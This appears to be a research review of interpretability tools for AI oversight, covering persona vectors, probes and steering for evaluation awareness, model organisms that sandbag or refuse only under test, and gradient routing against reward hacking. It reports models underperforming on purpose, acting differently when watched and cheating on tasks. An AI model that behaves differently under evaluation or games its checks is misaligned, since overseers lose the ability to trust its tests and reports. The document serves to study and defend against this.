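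Another option is to monitor whether the model is still in the assistant role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction that separates assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, from roles such as ghost and demon. The researchers prompted three open models to play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and found the direction along which the averages varied most. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B gradually came to claim that it was conscious, and its activations drifted away from the assistant end. Pushing them back whenever they fell below a threshold prevented the claims.

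Beckmann and Butlin used the same conversation to find out where the persona is active. They held the model at the assistant end of the axis only while it was writing. This hardly changed its activations along the axis while it read the user's messages, which suggests that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading their messages. A monitor that averaged over the whole conversation could therefore confuse a strange user with a strange assistant.

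Beckmann and Butlin also found that the persona persists through stored activations. As a model writes, its attention heads read keys and values saved from earlier tokens. They edited these saved values at the assistant's past tokens, without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model then called itself a "language model" in all ten trials, while without the edit it had called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten. This is a small preliminary test, but it suggests that an overseer who wants to restore the assistant mid-conversation may have to correct the stored activations as well as the current one.

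### Using persona vectors during training

Preventative steering uses a persona vector to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model a bad trait. The developer adds the vector for that trait during training and removes it before anyone uses the model.

To see why this could work, suppose that fitting the training data requires 5 units of a trait. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn to supply all 5. If steering already supplies 5, the weights don't need to learn any, and the trait disappears when the developer removes the steering vector. If the developer instead subtracts 5 units during training, the weights have to learn 10, and the finished model shows twice as much of the trait. Real networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, with only one run per condition, in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a bad persona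 during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

A useful method also has to let the model learn what the developer wants. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on data that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one of nine setups, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

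On average, preventative steering was among the best of the four existing methods they tested. Its main competitor was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour. Removing the unwanted concept from the activations during training, much as Nadaf did, gave a worse balance between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. When a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait, inoculation prompting worked poorly, but preventative steering succeeded in two of three setups. Riché and colleagues got somewhat better results with a removable set of weights trained to show the bad trait, although the uncertainty was too large to say how much better. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often kept less of the wanted one.

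Persona vectors can also identify bad data before training begins. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe the score that Chen and colleagues use for this. For a prompt $x$, a training answer $y$ and the model's own answer $y'$, it is

$$I = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

Subtracting the model's own score matters because any honest answer about a war crime may score high for evil. If the training answer scores 6 and the model's own answer scores 5, the difference is only 1. A training answer that scores 4 when the model's own answer scores 0 has a difference of 4, and is more likely to change the model's character.

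Kowal and colleagues tested this formula and other ways of ranking examples on four datasets that were half harmless and half bad. They removed the examples with the highest scores, trained the model again, and found less of the bad trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the formula and 1,161 with influence functions, a standard method that estimates how each example would change the model through its weights. Their own method, which combines influence functions with a persona vector, filtered the data best but was as slow as influence functions. A developer could screen a large dataset with the formula and use the slower method only for doubtful examples. Screening doesn't train the model against the monitor, so it puts less pressure on the model to hide the trait.

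### Traits that change during reasoning

A reasoning model can also change character within a single response. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of o3-mini for writing insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Herrmann and colleagues looked for such changes in the activations by scoring eight persona vectors at every token. Their personas are ways of working on a problem, such as an interpreter who reads the question, an explorer who tries out ideas and an arbiter who commits to an answer.

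On average across many responses from four models, the interpreter was strongest at the beginning and the arbiter at the end, with the explorer and the solver active in between. But the scores described individual paragraphs poorly. They matched another model's labels for the text better than a ranking by label frequency did in only two of the four models. They also predicted whether the final answer would be correct no better than scores along random directions did, so most of their predictive power probably had little to do with personas.

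Steering towards or away from particular personas in chosen paragraphs raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in three models but lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. These experiments concern styles of problem-solving, and we don't know whether a harmful persona would appear just as briefly. If it did, a monitor that averaged scores over the response could easily miss it, because a trait that scored 10 for 5% of the tokens and 0 for the rest would average only 0.5.

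## Can a monitor tell when a model behaves differently under test?

Developers decide whether a model is safe to release largely by testing it, but a test is only informative if the model would act the same way in ordinary use. Suppose a model helps with 20% of harmful requests from real users but with none that it thinks are tests. If it recognises 90% of test prompts, it will help with only 2% of them, and testers will underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten.

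Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This ability is harmless if the model acts the same way whether or not it is being tested, but testers can't easily check that from its behavior alone. According to Longterm Wiki, the evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness so strong in Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment. An overseer with access to activations might be able to detect when a model has classified a prompt as a test. Better still, the overseer might switch off that recognition and observe how the model behaves without it.

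### Reading whether a model takes a prompt for a test

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their most useful probe from pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was being evaluated, one answered "yes" and the other "no". At layer 23, it separated descriptions of testing from descriptions of ordinary use with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length. They chose the layer using the same questions they tested the probe on, so the score is probably a little high.

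They then ran this probe on four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94% of those about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of the role-playing ones and 37% of those about lying. Some of the prompts were dialogues written by another model, so the probe may have detected their artificial style. That style is still a problem for testers, because the tested model could react to it too.

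In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tried a similar method on six open models with up to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, the resulting direction separated real chats from honesty-benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, which was usually in the middle of the network or later. But in several layers of the Olmo models, it did worse than chance. Chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic, length and style, and a probe can respond to those differences even if it was trained on matched pairs.

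A particular worry is that benchmark-style formatting can give a test away. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models whether conversations came from a test. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts where formatting was no longer a clue to the purpose, the best model reached only 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

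Rewriting a set of questions cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on its activations for the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence of an internal distinction that doesn't depend on format. I would want the probe to pass the formatting test as well, because a rewrite usually keeps the subject matter, and that may be enough to tell the two groups apart.

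### What steering changes in words and in conduct

Detecting the signal proved much easier than using it to control the model. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to sandbag on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with single features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, so much of that effect may have nothing to do with tests. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model it was deployed recovered 83%, so the sandbagging did depend on what the model was told about its situation.

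Other experiments changed what models wrote about being tested. Heidari and colleagues had a judge model score responses for awareness of being tested, from 0 (no sign) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Nayan and colleagues cite an earlier result for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in which steering raised the share of responses that showed awareness from 17.8% to 58.0%, and steering in the opposite direction cut it to 0.8%.

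A model can mention a test and then behave exactly as it would have anyway, so what it says about tests is a poor substitute for measuring its behavior. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured behavior and found that steering test awareness can change how far models comply with harmful requests. Nayan and colleagues found the same in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering at a single layer had done very little in three other models, so they added a vector at layers 4, 9 and 15 at once. The success rate of harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points, and random vectors had no such effect.

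Surprisingly, steering Llama towards "evaluation" made it more likely to comply, and steering it towards "deployment" made it safer. Yet when Nayan and colleagues told 35 models in words that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell by 4.8 points. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. The vector and the sentence therefore have different effects, and an overseer who steered a model towards "deployment" could not assume that it would act as it does with real users.

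### Several abilities, shaped by fine-tuning

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures that might all be called evaluation awareness. These included how well a model recognises tests, how well it recognises them when the format gives no clues, how clearly a probe can distinguish tests from non-tests, and how much framing changes the model's response to harmful requests. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures correlated significantly across models. The framing of harmful requests had less effect on the responses of models that were better at recognising tests (correlation −0.79), and differences in model size did not explain this.

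Models' recognition of tests had a correlation of only −0.11 with the strength of the probe's signal. Each comparison included only 32 to 36 models, so a correlation had to reach about 0.35 to count as significant, and weaker links may exist. A clear probe signal does not necessarily mean that a model will say it is being tested, let alone act on it.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap within single models. Across 1,000 prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. A high correlation was hard to achieve because every prompt came from the same benchmark and almost every response scored 0. Even so, an overseer could not use this probe to guess which responses would mention a test.

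Fine-tuning seems to affect a model's ability to recognise tests more than size does. In Nayan and colleagues' data, instruction tuning raised the AUC for recognising tests by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.07. Heidari and colleagues compared stages of training in Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from each one. The base models already separated tests from chats. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, made the separation sharper and changed its direction. The cosine between the directions before and after was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

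The direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning. The cosines stayed at or above 0.998 through two further stages, preference training and training to reason. A probe fitted after supervised fine-tuning might therefore keep working through the rest of training, at least in these models. The effect of steering grew from stage to stage in the 7B model, but in the 32B model it was largest before any fine-tuning.

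### An audit of a gap that researchers installed

Nobody knows how much test awareness changes behaviour in any of these models, so nobody can say whether an intervention has removed all of that change. *Routing Subspaces* avoids this problem by creating a difference in behaviour on purpose. The figures below come from the version submitted anonymously to NeurIPS 2026. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) list the paper as forthcoming there, by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz.

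The researchers fine-tuned small open models to respond differently to two framings of the same question. For sandbagging, the models learned to do badly on science questions presented as a capability test and normally on the same questions from a user. For refusal, they learned to refuse sensitive requests that looked like an auditor's and accept casual ones. The third behaviour was sycophancy, measured as agreement with the user's stated preference. The gap is

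$$\gamma = r_D - r_E$$

where $r_D$ is the rate of the behaviour (correct answers, compliance or agreement) on ordinary prompts and $r_E$ is the rate on test-framed ones.

To locate the change, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's attention outputs with the original model's, a few layers at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring layers 14 to 17 together removed 94% of the sandbagging gap, although restoring any single layer removed no more than about a third. Restoring a group of layers at a similar relative depth, just past the middle, removed between 82% and 100% of the gap in three other models but only 58% in Gemma-2-9B.

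They then took the difference of averages between the two framings, at the last token of the prompt, as a direction $\hat d$. On new questions, they changed each activation $h$ in a four-layer window by

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

If an activation extends 3 units along the direction, setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves 0 units and setting it to 2 leaves −3. The main experiment set $\lambda$ to 2. The table gives the gap before and after, in percentage points.

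| Model | Sandbagging | Sycophancy | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.8 → −0.8 | 49.6 → 30.8 | 32.1 → 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.0 → 14.5 | 69.2 → 67.9 | 61.1 → −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.8 → 27.3 | 70.8 → 22.1 | 79.6 → 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.8 → 6.8 | 62.5 → 62.5 | 53.9 → 26.4 |

The edit narrowed the gap between test and ordinary behaviour by more than 12 points in ten of the twelve settings and barely changed it in the other two, both involving sycophancy. Behaviour on ordinary prompts changed by at most 6.1 points, so the edit mostly made the models act under test as they did in ordinary use. In Qwen, compliance with auditor-style requests rose from about 4% to 79%. This doesn't help block those requests, but it gives testers what they need by exposing the hidden behaviour.

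The sandbagging result also meets the test of selection. In a larger run on Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on test-framed questions was 16.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must have been avoiding answers it could identify as correct. The edit raised accuracy to 46.0%, about the same as on ordinary questions. A constant push towards one letter couldn't produce this recovery, since the correct letter varies. Adding the direction to ordinary prompts also lowered accuracy to 16.3%, which suggests that it induced sandbagging.

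### How specific was the edit?

The researchers compared the fitted direction with several alternatives. Removing a random direction never moved the gap by more than half a point in any of the twelve settings, and editing layers outside the window never moved it by more than two points. In Gemma-2-2B, removing directions for contrasts such as formal versus casual writing barely changed accuracy on test-framed questions.

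Some of these controls are weaker than they look. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions captures very little of any activation, so removing it should do almost nothing. The random and wrong-layer controls also used $\lambda = 1$, half the strength used in the main experiment. This hardly matters for sandbagging in Gemma-2-2B, where removing the fitted direction from test-framed prompts at $\lambda = 1$ cut the gap from 28.3 points to 0.7. The comparison is less fair in the other settings.

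The averages can also hide differences between questions. For refusal in Gemma-2-2B, the gap closed almost completely on average, but 56% of the questions that started with a clear gap still had one afterwards. Some of those gaps must have reversed and cancelled out others. The refusal results come from only 28 questions per model.

The audit avoids one common way of exaggerating an effect because it uses a difference of averages, not a direction trained to change the output as much as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a direction trained this way can have a larger effect than the network's whole state. In one small model, swapping a single trained direction moved the verdict on a film review three times as far as swapping the entire input.

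A direction can also work without representing what its name suggests. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace that could correct models' judgements of arithmetic, which suggested that it represented truth. On new examples, however, a probe on it predicted the model's own answer perfectly but the true answer no better than chance. The audit's direction could be mislabelled in a similar way. After the fine-tuning, the model underperforms or refuses on every test-framed prompt, so the direction may represent the model's choice to respond that way rather than its recognition of a test.

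### Why did sycophancy resist?

The researchers suggest that the sycophancy gap in the two flat settings either involves more than one direction or lies at a different depth. Depth is at least part of the explanation for Llama. Their fixed rule for choosing layers put the edit at layers 17 to 20, while patching had located the sandbagging gap at layers 14 to 17. On a smaller set of 50 questions, editing layers 14 to 17 reduced the sycophancy gap by 20 points, compared with 2 points for layers 17 to 20.

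The result for Gemma-2-9B is less stable than it appears in the table. In the same smaller trial, editing the model's default layers cut the gap from 67 points to 39, but editing those layers barely changed the gap in the main experiment. Until someone reconciles the two results, they provide little evidence about whether the method works at those layers.

The prompts may also be a problem. The test-framed version of each sycophancy question omits a cue that the ordinary version includes, apparently the user's preference. If so, the gap measures whether the model has been told what the user wants rather than whether it takes the prompt for a test. Before the edit, agreement on test-framed prompts was zero in all four models.

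Permanent changes were less reliable than edits made while the model runs. Removing the direction from the output weights closed the gap in two of four settings but removed only 6% and 7% of it in the other two. Penalising up to ten leading directions while fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B didn't prevent the gap. The model learned the behaviour along somewhat different directions instead.

### What a deliberately installed gap can't tell us

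All the models in the audit are model organisms, and their flaw may be much simpler than one that arises on its own. The fine-tuning lasted 1,550 steps, changed only the attention weights, and rewarded a single rule tied to fixed templates. Such training probably favors one compact switch. Ordinary training involves many kinds of test, with many cues and no single rule for responding to them, and the weak correlations that Nayan and colleagues found suggest a less tidy result.

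Some direct evidence also suggests that the installed switch differs from what models learn naturally. In the audit, the fitted direction was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the same two framings in the original model, with cosines below 0.19. In Olmo 3, ordinary fine-tuning changed the direction much less, with cosines of 0.72 and 0.83. The two studies used different prompts, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But they are consistent with the short fine-tune having added something new alongside the model's existing representation of being tested. If so, finding the new part is little practice for finding the existing one.

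A model organism is still useful for ruling out methods. A method that can't find a gap when its makers know exactly where to look is unlikely to find one in a model nobody has tampered with. Success on a model organism is harder to interpret. The researchers limit their conclusions to multiple-choice questions and models of at most 9 billion parameters, and they have not tried the audit on publicly released fine-tuned models.

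### Frontier models in 2026

Anthropic has used a related method on its own models, without first making them behave differently under test. According to Longterm Wiki, its researchers suppressed features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of responses that mentioned being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the features, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

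Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a similar experiment. As summarised in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing vectors for test awareness and related concepts made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful system prompts. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

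These increases may reveal behaviour that test awareness had been hiding. They could also result from damage to the model, as with the persona subspace that Nadaf removed, because a model that can no longer spot a false pretext might help with misuse even if it had never behaved differently under test.

Later models show more awareness of being tested. In June, Anthropic called the rate of such awareness in Mythos 5 significant and said the model did not always put it into words. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

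The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the company obtained them. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

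cheema's complaint is that the system card doesn't say how the choices changed, or by how much. A model that notices a test might behave better than usual, or it might only add a remark about the scenario being artificial. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the 43% should lower confidence in the audit slightly or a great deal.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with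 it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task.

The experiment doesn't look inside the model, but it shows a measurable gap in behavior that nobody is known to have installed, which audits of frontier models have lacked. Anthropic could suppress the model's test-awareness vectors while leaving the extra line in the prompt. If cheating rose back towards 34%, and random vectors of the same size had no such effect, that would be much better evidence of a working switch than any of the results from model organisms.

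## How do switches form in training, and can training decide where they sit?

Researchers found most of the candidate switches described so far by searching models that were already trained. A theory of when training produces a switch would make the search easier, and it would be easier still if developers could decide in advance where to put one. Researchers have worked on both. The theory starts from the same gated networks as the two-number example.

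### A race between pathways

Saxe and colleagues study networks in which every layer is linear and gates open or close whole paths for each input. Suppose there are $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, which makes $M^2$ tasks of turning one kind into another. The network could use a separate hidden path for each task or send many tasks through the same one. Let $P$ be the number of tasks that share a hidden path. For one pattern in the data, let $b$ be the strength of the hidden layer's weights and $a$ the strength of the weights before and after it. Leaving out a constant that sets the time scale, the weights grow at the rates

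$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\,ab\,(s - a^2 b\,d), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,a^2\,(s - a^2 b\,d)$$

Here $s$ measures how closely the output follows the input, and $d$ measures how much the input varies. The bracket is the remaining error, and learning stops when it reaches zero.

With ten kinds of input and ten of output, there are 100 tasks. If each task has its own path, $P$ is 1 and both fractions are 1/100. If all the tasks share one path, $P$ is 100, so the first fraction is 1/10 and the second is 1. From the same starting weights, the shared hidden layer learns 100 times as fast as a dedicated one, and the layers around it learn ten times as fast. The shared path learns faster because all 100 tasks train it, instead of just one. In a network that contains both kinds of path, the shared path should remove most of the error before the dedicated paths have learned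 much.

This bias helps a network generalise. When Saxe and colleagues trained each kind of input with about 40% of the kinds of output, the network reliably learned the shared solution and could also perform the combinations it had never seen. This result depended on starting from small weights. Networks that started from large weights learned the trained combinations equally well but failed on the others.

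The equations are exact only under strong assumptions: the gates are supplied by hand, the data break down into patterns shared by all the paths, and the initial weights have a form that matches those patterns. Simulations that start from small random weights stay close to the predictions. The race is less firmly established, because Saxe and colleagues infer it mainly from the learning speeds of networks that each have a single degree of sharing.

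The theory is only suggestive for ordinary networks. Saxe and colleagues trained a ReLU network to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on, and its progress closely followed that of a gated network with one path for each of the four possible cases. But this was one small task, and the researchers had chosen the gates to suit it. If language models learn in a similar way, a response needed for many subjects, such as refusal, should tend to develop one shared path. But harmful and harmless tasks would also share a path for any computation they have in common, and an overseer who closed that path would disable both.

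### The same weights can take different steps

An ordinary network has to set its gates from its own activations. This is easier to see in a looped transformer because it applies the same few layers repeatedly, so any difference between passes must come from the state that enters the layers.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) trained small looped transformers to follow a chain of links from a starting point and name the place eight links later. Training rewarded only the final answer. The model's answer, decoded after each loop, sometimes moved forward one link per loop and sometimes two, and it stopped moving at the target.

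They then tried to control how many links the model moved in one extra loop. They froze the model and trained a linear layer to change its state before that loop. The layer acted on each token separately, so it couldn't look up a link by itself. One version made the model move one link further on 99.6% of new examples, compared with 48.2% without it. Another made it move two links further 98.2% of the time. Control weakened when they used the layers repeatedly. By the third extra loop, the model was in the right place 56.3% of the time with the one-link layer and 23.6% with the two-link layer.

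Wu and colleagues separated the two parts of an attention head to find out how the state selects the step. The attention pattern determines which tokens the head reads, and the values are what it reads there. Suppose in the first run C leads to D, and the model is at C. In the second run, A leads to B, C leads to E, and the model is at A. If we copy the attention pattern from the first run into the second, the head should read the second run's link from C, so the answer should change from B to E. Copying the head's whole output instead should change the answer to D.

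Copying the pattern gave E in 77.8% of cases, and copying the output gave D in 80.9%. E wasn't the answer in either original run, so the pattern can't have carried it over as ready-made content. The test also worked in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, on a task about who holds a letter after several people have passed it on, with rates of 71.1% and 93.8% respectively. Swapping attention patterns between a one-link run and a two-link run of the small model also switched which of the two steps it took.

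This is some of the clearest evidence in any transformer that an internal state selects a computation. The selection was partly artificial, though, because the linear layers were trained to produce the steps, and Wu and colleagues chose models that already seemed to use both kinds. Attention patterns carried only part of the effect. In the small models, copying them from steered runs into unsteered ones raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% under full steering.

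In five matched pairs of models from the same study, changing the training signal for the intermediate loops changed which steps the linear layer could later bring out. Wu and colleagues conclude that the layer selects among computations the model has already learned. If so, an overseer could use such a switch only to choose among the options training had provided.

### What happens when a router is built in

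Developers could also add a router to the architecture and let training decide how to use it. Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, did this in a model with 433 million parameters. Each attention head learns four directions, and a small router reads the average of the text so far as a single vector and decides how much of each direction to remove from the head's output:

$$o' = o - \sum_{k=1}^{4} r_k\,(o \cdot d_k)\,d_k$$

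Here $o$ is the head's output, $d_k$ is a direction of length 1, and $r_k$ is the router's setting, between 0 and 1. If the output is (3, 4) and one direction is (1, 0), a setting of 1 leaves (0, 4) and a setting of 0 changes nothing. This is directional ablation, except that the model learns the directions and sets the strength for each text.

The model came to depend completely on the router. With every router setting at zero, its accuracy on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, fell from 93.4% to 0.0%. Removing the three attention heads most associated with induction left accuracy at 92.5%. Taylor trained only one model of each kind, so we don't know whether another run would develop the same dependence.

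A model can depend totally on its router without the router selecting the task. On the prompt "The capital of France is", the score for "Paris" fell from 4.73 to −6.21 with all settings at zero, but only to 4.10 with every setting fixed at one half. On this prompt, the model needed some suppression but hardly needed the router's particular choices. Those choices seem to matter for text in general. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 15 with the learned router and 3,575 with the best constant setting that Taylor found.

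The most important settings would be of little use to a monitor because they were nearly the same for every input. Layer 9's settings varied 127 times less than layer 0's, yet turning off routing in layer 9 raised perplexity from 15.0 to 57.6. Layer 0's settings varied most with the subject of the text, such as code or mathematics, but turning off routing there slightly improved the model's predictions. The model with the router also did worse than an ordinary one on six of seven standard multiple-choice benchmarks, although most of the differences were within the margin of error.

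### Deciding where a network learns something

Taylor's router learned its role without guidance. Gradient routing instead lets developers decide which part of a network learns from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only the backward pass of training, in which the network works out how each parameter should move to reduce the error. In a simplified form, the update for a group of parameters $\theta_k$ on example $i$ is

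$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\, m_k(i)\, \nabla_{\theta_k} L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the error on that example and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_k(i)$ is 1 if the example may update the group and 0 if it may not. Cloud and colleagues usually put the masks on the gradients that flow back through chosen activations, which takes only a few lines of code. The whole network still takes part in making each prediction.

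Suppose a model predicts $a + b$, both parameters start at 0, and the right answer for a certain kind of text is 1. Ordinary training moves both to 0.5, so deleting $b$ afterwards leaves half of what the model learned. If a mask blocks updates to $a$, training moves $b$ to 1, and deleting $b$ removes all of what the model learned.

Suppose the next text of the same kind has no label, so no mask applies. The model already predicts 1, so the error is zero and $a$ stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues call the general version of this effect absorption. Once one region has learned to handle a subject, it also handles unlabelled examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. If absorption is reliable, developers don't need to find every example of what they want to isolate. Cloud and colleagues tested the method in three ways.

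In the first experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model to put a concept in a chosen place. Wherever the next word to predict was "California", they let the training signal pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension also pointed towards words such as "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", though they had routed only "California". Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

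The second removed a capability from a 28-million-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues added neurons to the model, routed words from stories about forests and trees to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of these stories were labelled, this reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

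They then applied the method to 20 virology-related words in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the chosen region at first hurt the model's performance on general text even more than on text about hazardous biology. After a short repair on general text and further training on two biology examples, the model's loss was 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general text. Most of the difference remained when they left the 20 words out of the score.

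The third experiment concerned behaviour that people can check only occasionally. A small network moved around a 5 × 5 grid, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The network could see whether each square was under oversight. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to seek a nearby ghost when unobserved. Cloud and colleagues instead gave the network two experts and a gate. When they could see where a run ended, they used that run to train only the expert for that destination and trained the gate to match. Unobserved runs trained the whole network as usual.

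Afterwards, they used only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares under oversight, it did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much oversight, and it had some success even at 1%. This is an unusually direct example of training placing a goal-like behaviour behind a known switch. However, the network was tiny, and the method works only if the network still behaves sensibly without the removed expert.

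### Gradient routing at larger scale

The language models used in these experiments have grown from under a billion parameters in 2024 to 32 billion in October 2026. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) improved the method by masking the parameter updates, and measured how much knowledge leaked outside the chosen region. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When 144 million words and word pieces of Spanish were unlabeled, the rest of the network learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

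They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed seven times as much biology text to relearn the subject as it did after a standard unlearning method, which edits a model after training. Their method took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to build modules that a developer can turn on and off. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. One training run closely approximated five models, each trained from scratch without some of this material. They also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. At every size, removing the virology module was about as effective as leaving virology out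 of the training data.

The larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject, but they were still better at it than the smaller models. Removal therefore doesn't hold a capability at a fixed safe level as models grow. In most of these experiments, adding small trainable matrices to a model trained on filtered data worked as well as the modules. The modules did better when half of the data had no labels, and when several of them were on at once. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

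The largest experiments apply gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two sets of neurons, called "retain" and "forget", to a finished model. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training on that attempt updates only the forget neurons, while training on other attempts updates both sets. The developer deletes the forget neurons before anyone uses the model.

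Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle that allowed three ways to cheat, only one of which the monitor could detect. When they subtracted points for detected cheating, the model stopped using that trick but used another on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts during training, almost always in the detectable way. Deleting the forget neurons then reduced all cheating to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without routing during training, deleting the neurons left cheating at about 22%.

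A weak monitor was enough because it never affected the reward. Training therefore didn't push the model from the visible trick to a hidden one, and hidden tricks didn't develop. This doesn't explain some smaller experiments, in which the model kept producing cheats the monitor couldn't detect and deletion still suppressed them.

Absorption is an obvious candidate, but the evidence for it is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the neurons set aside for Spanish, as absorption predicts. Ward and colleagues ran exploratory tests for a similar pattern and did not find a strong one.

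Ward and colleagues trained the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on recorded solutions to programming tasks instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while the original model cheated on about 30% of them. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring a direct instruction isn't always desirable. Without that prompt, the advantage of routing was unclear, because a version without it also cheated rarely and solved more tasks. Each result for this model comes from a single training run.

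The method can remove too much or too little. A model may learn a useful skill in the forget neurons and lose it when the developer deletes them. If the forget neurons learn only the visible form of cheating, other forms may remain in the rest of the network.

### Safety training can change the router and leave the experts unsafe

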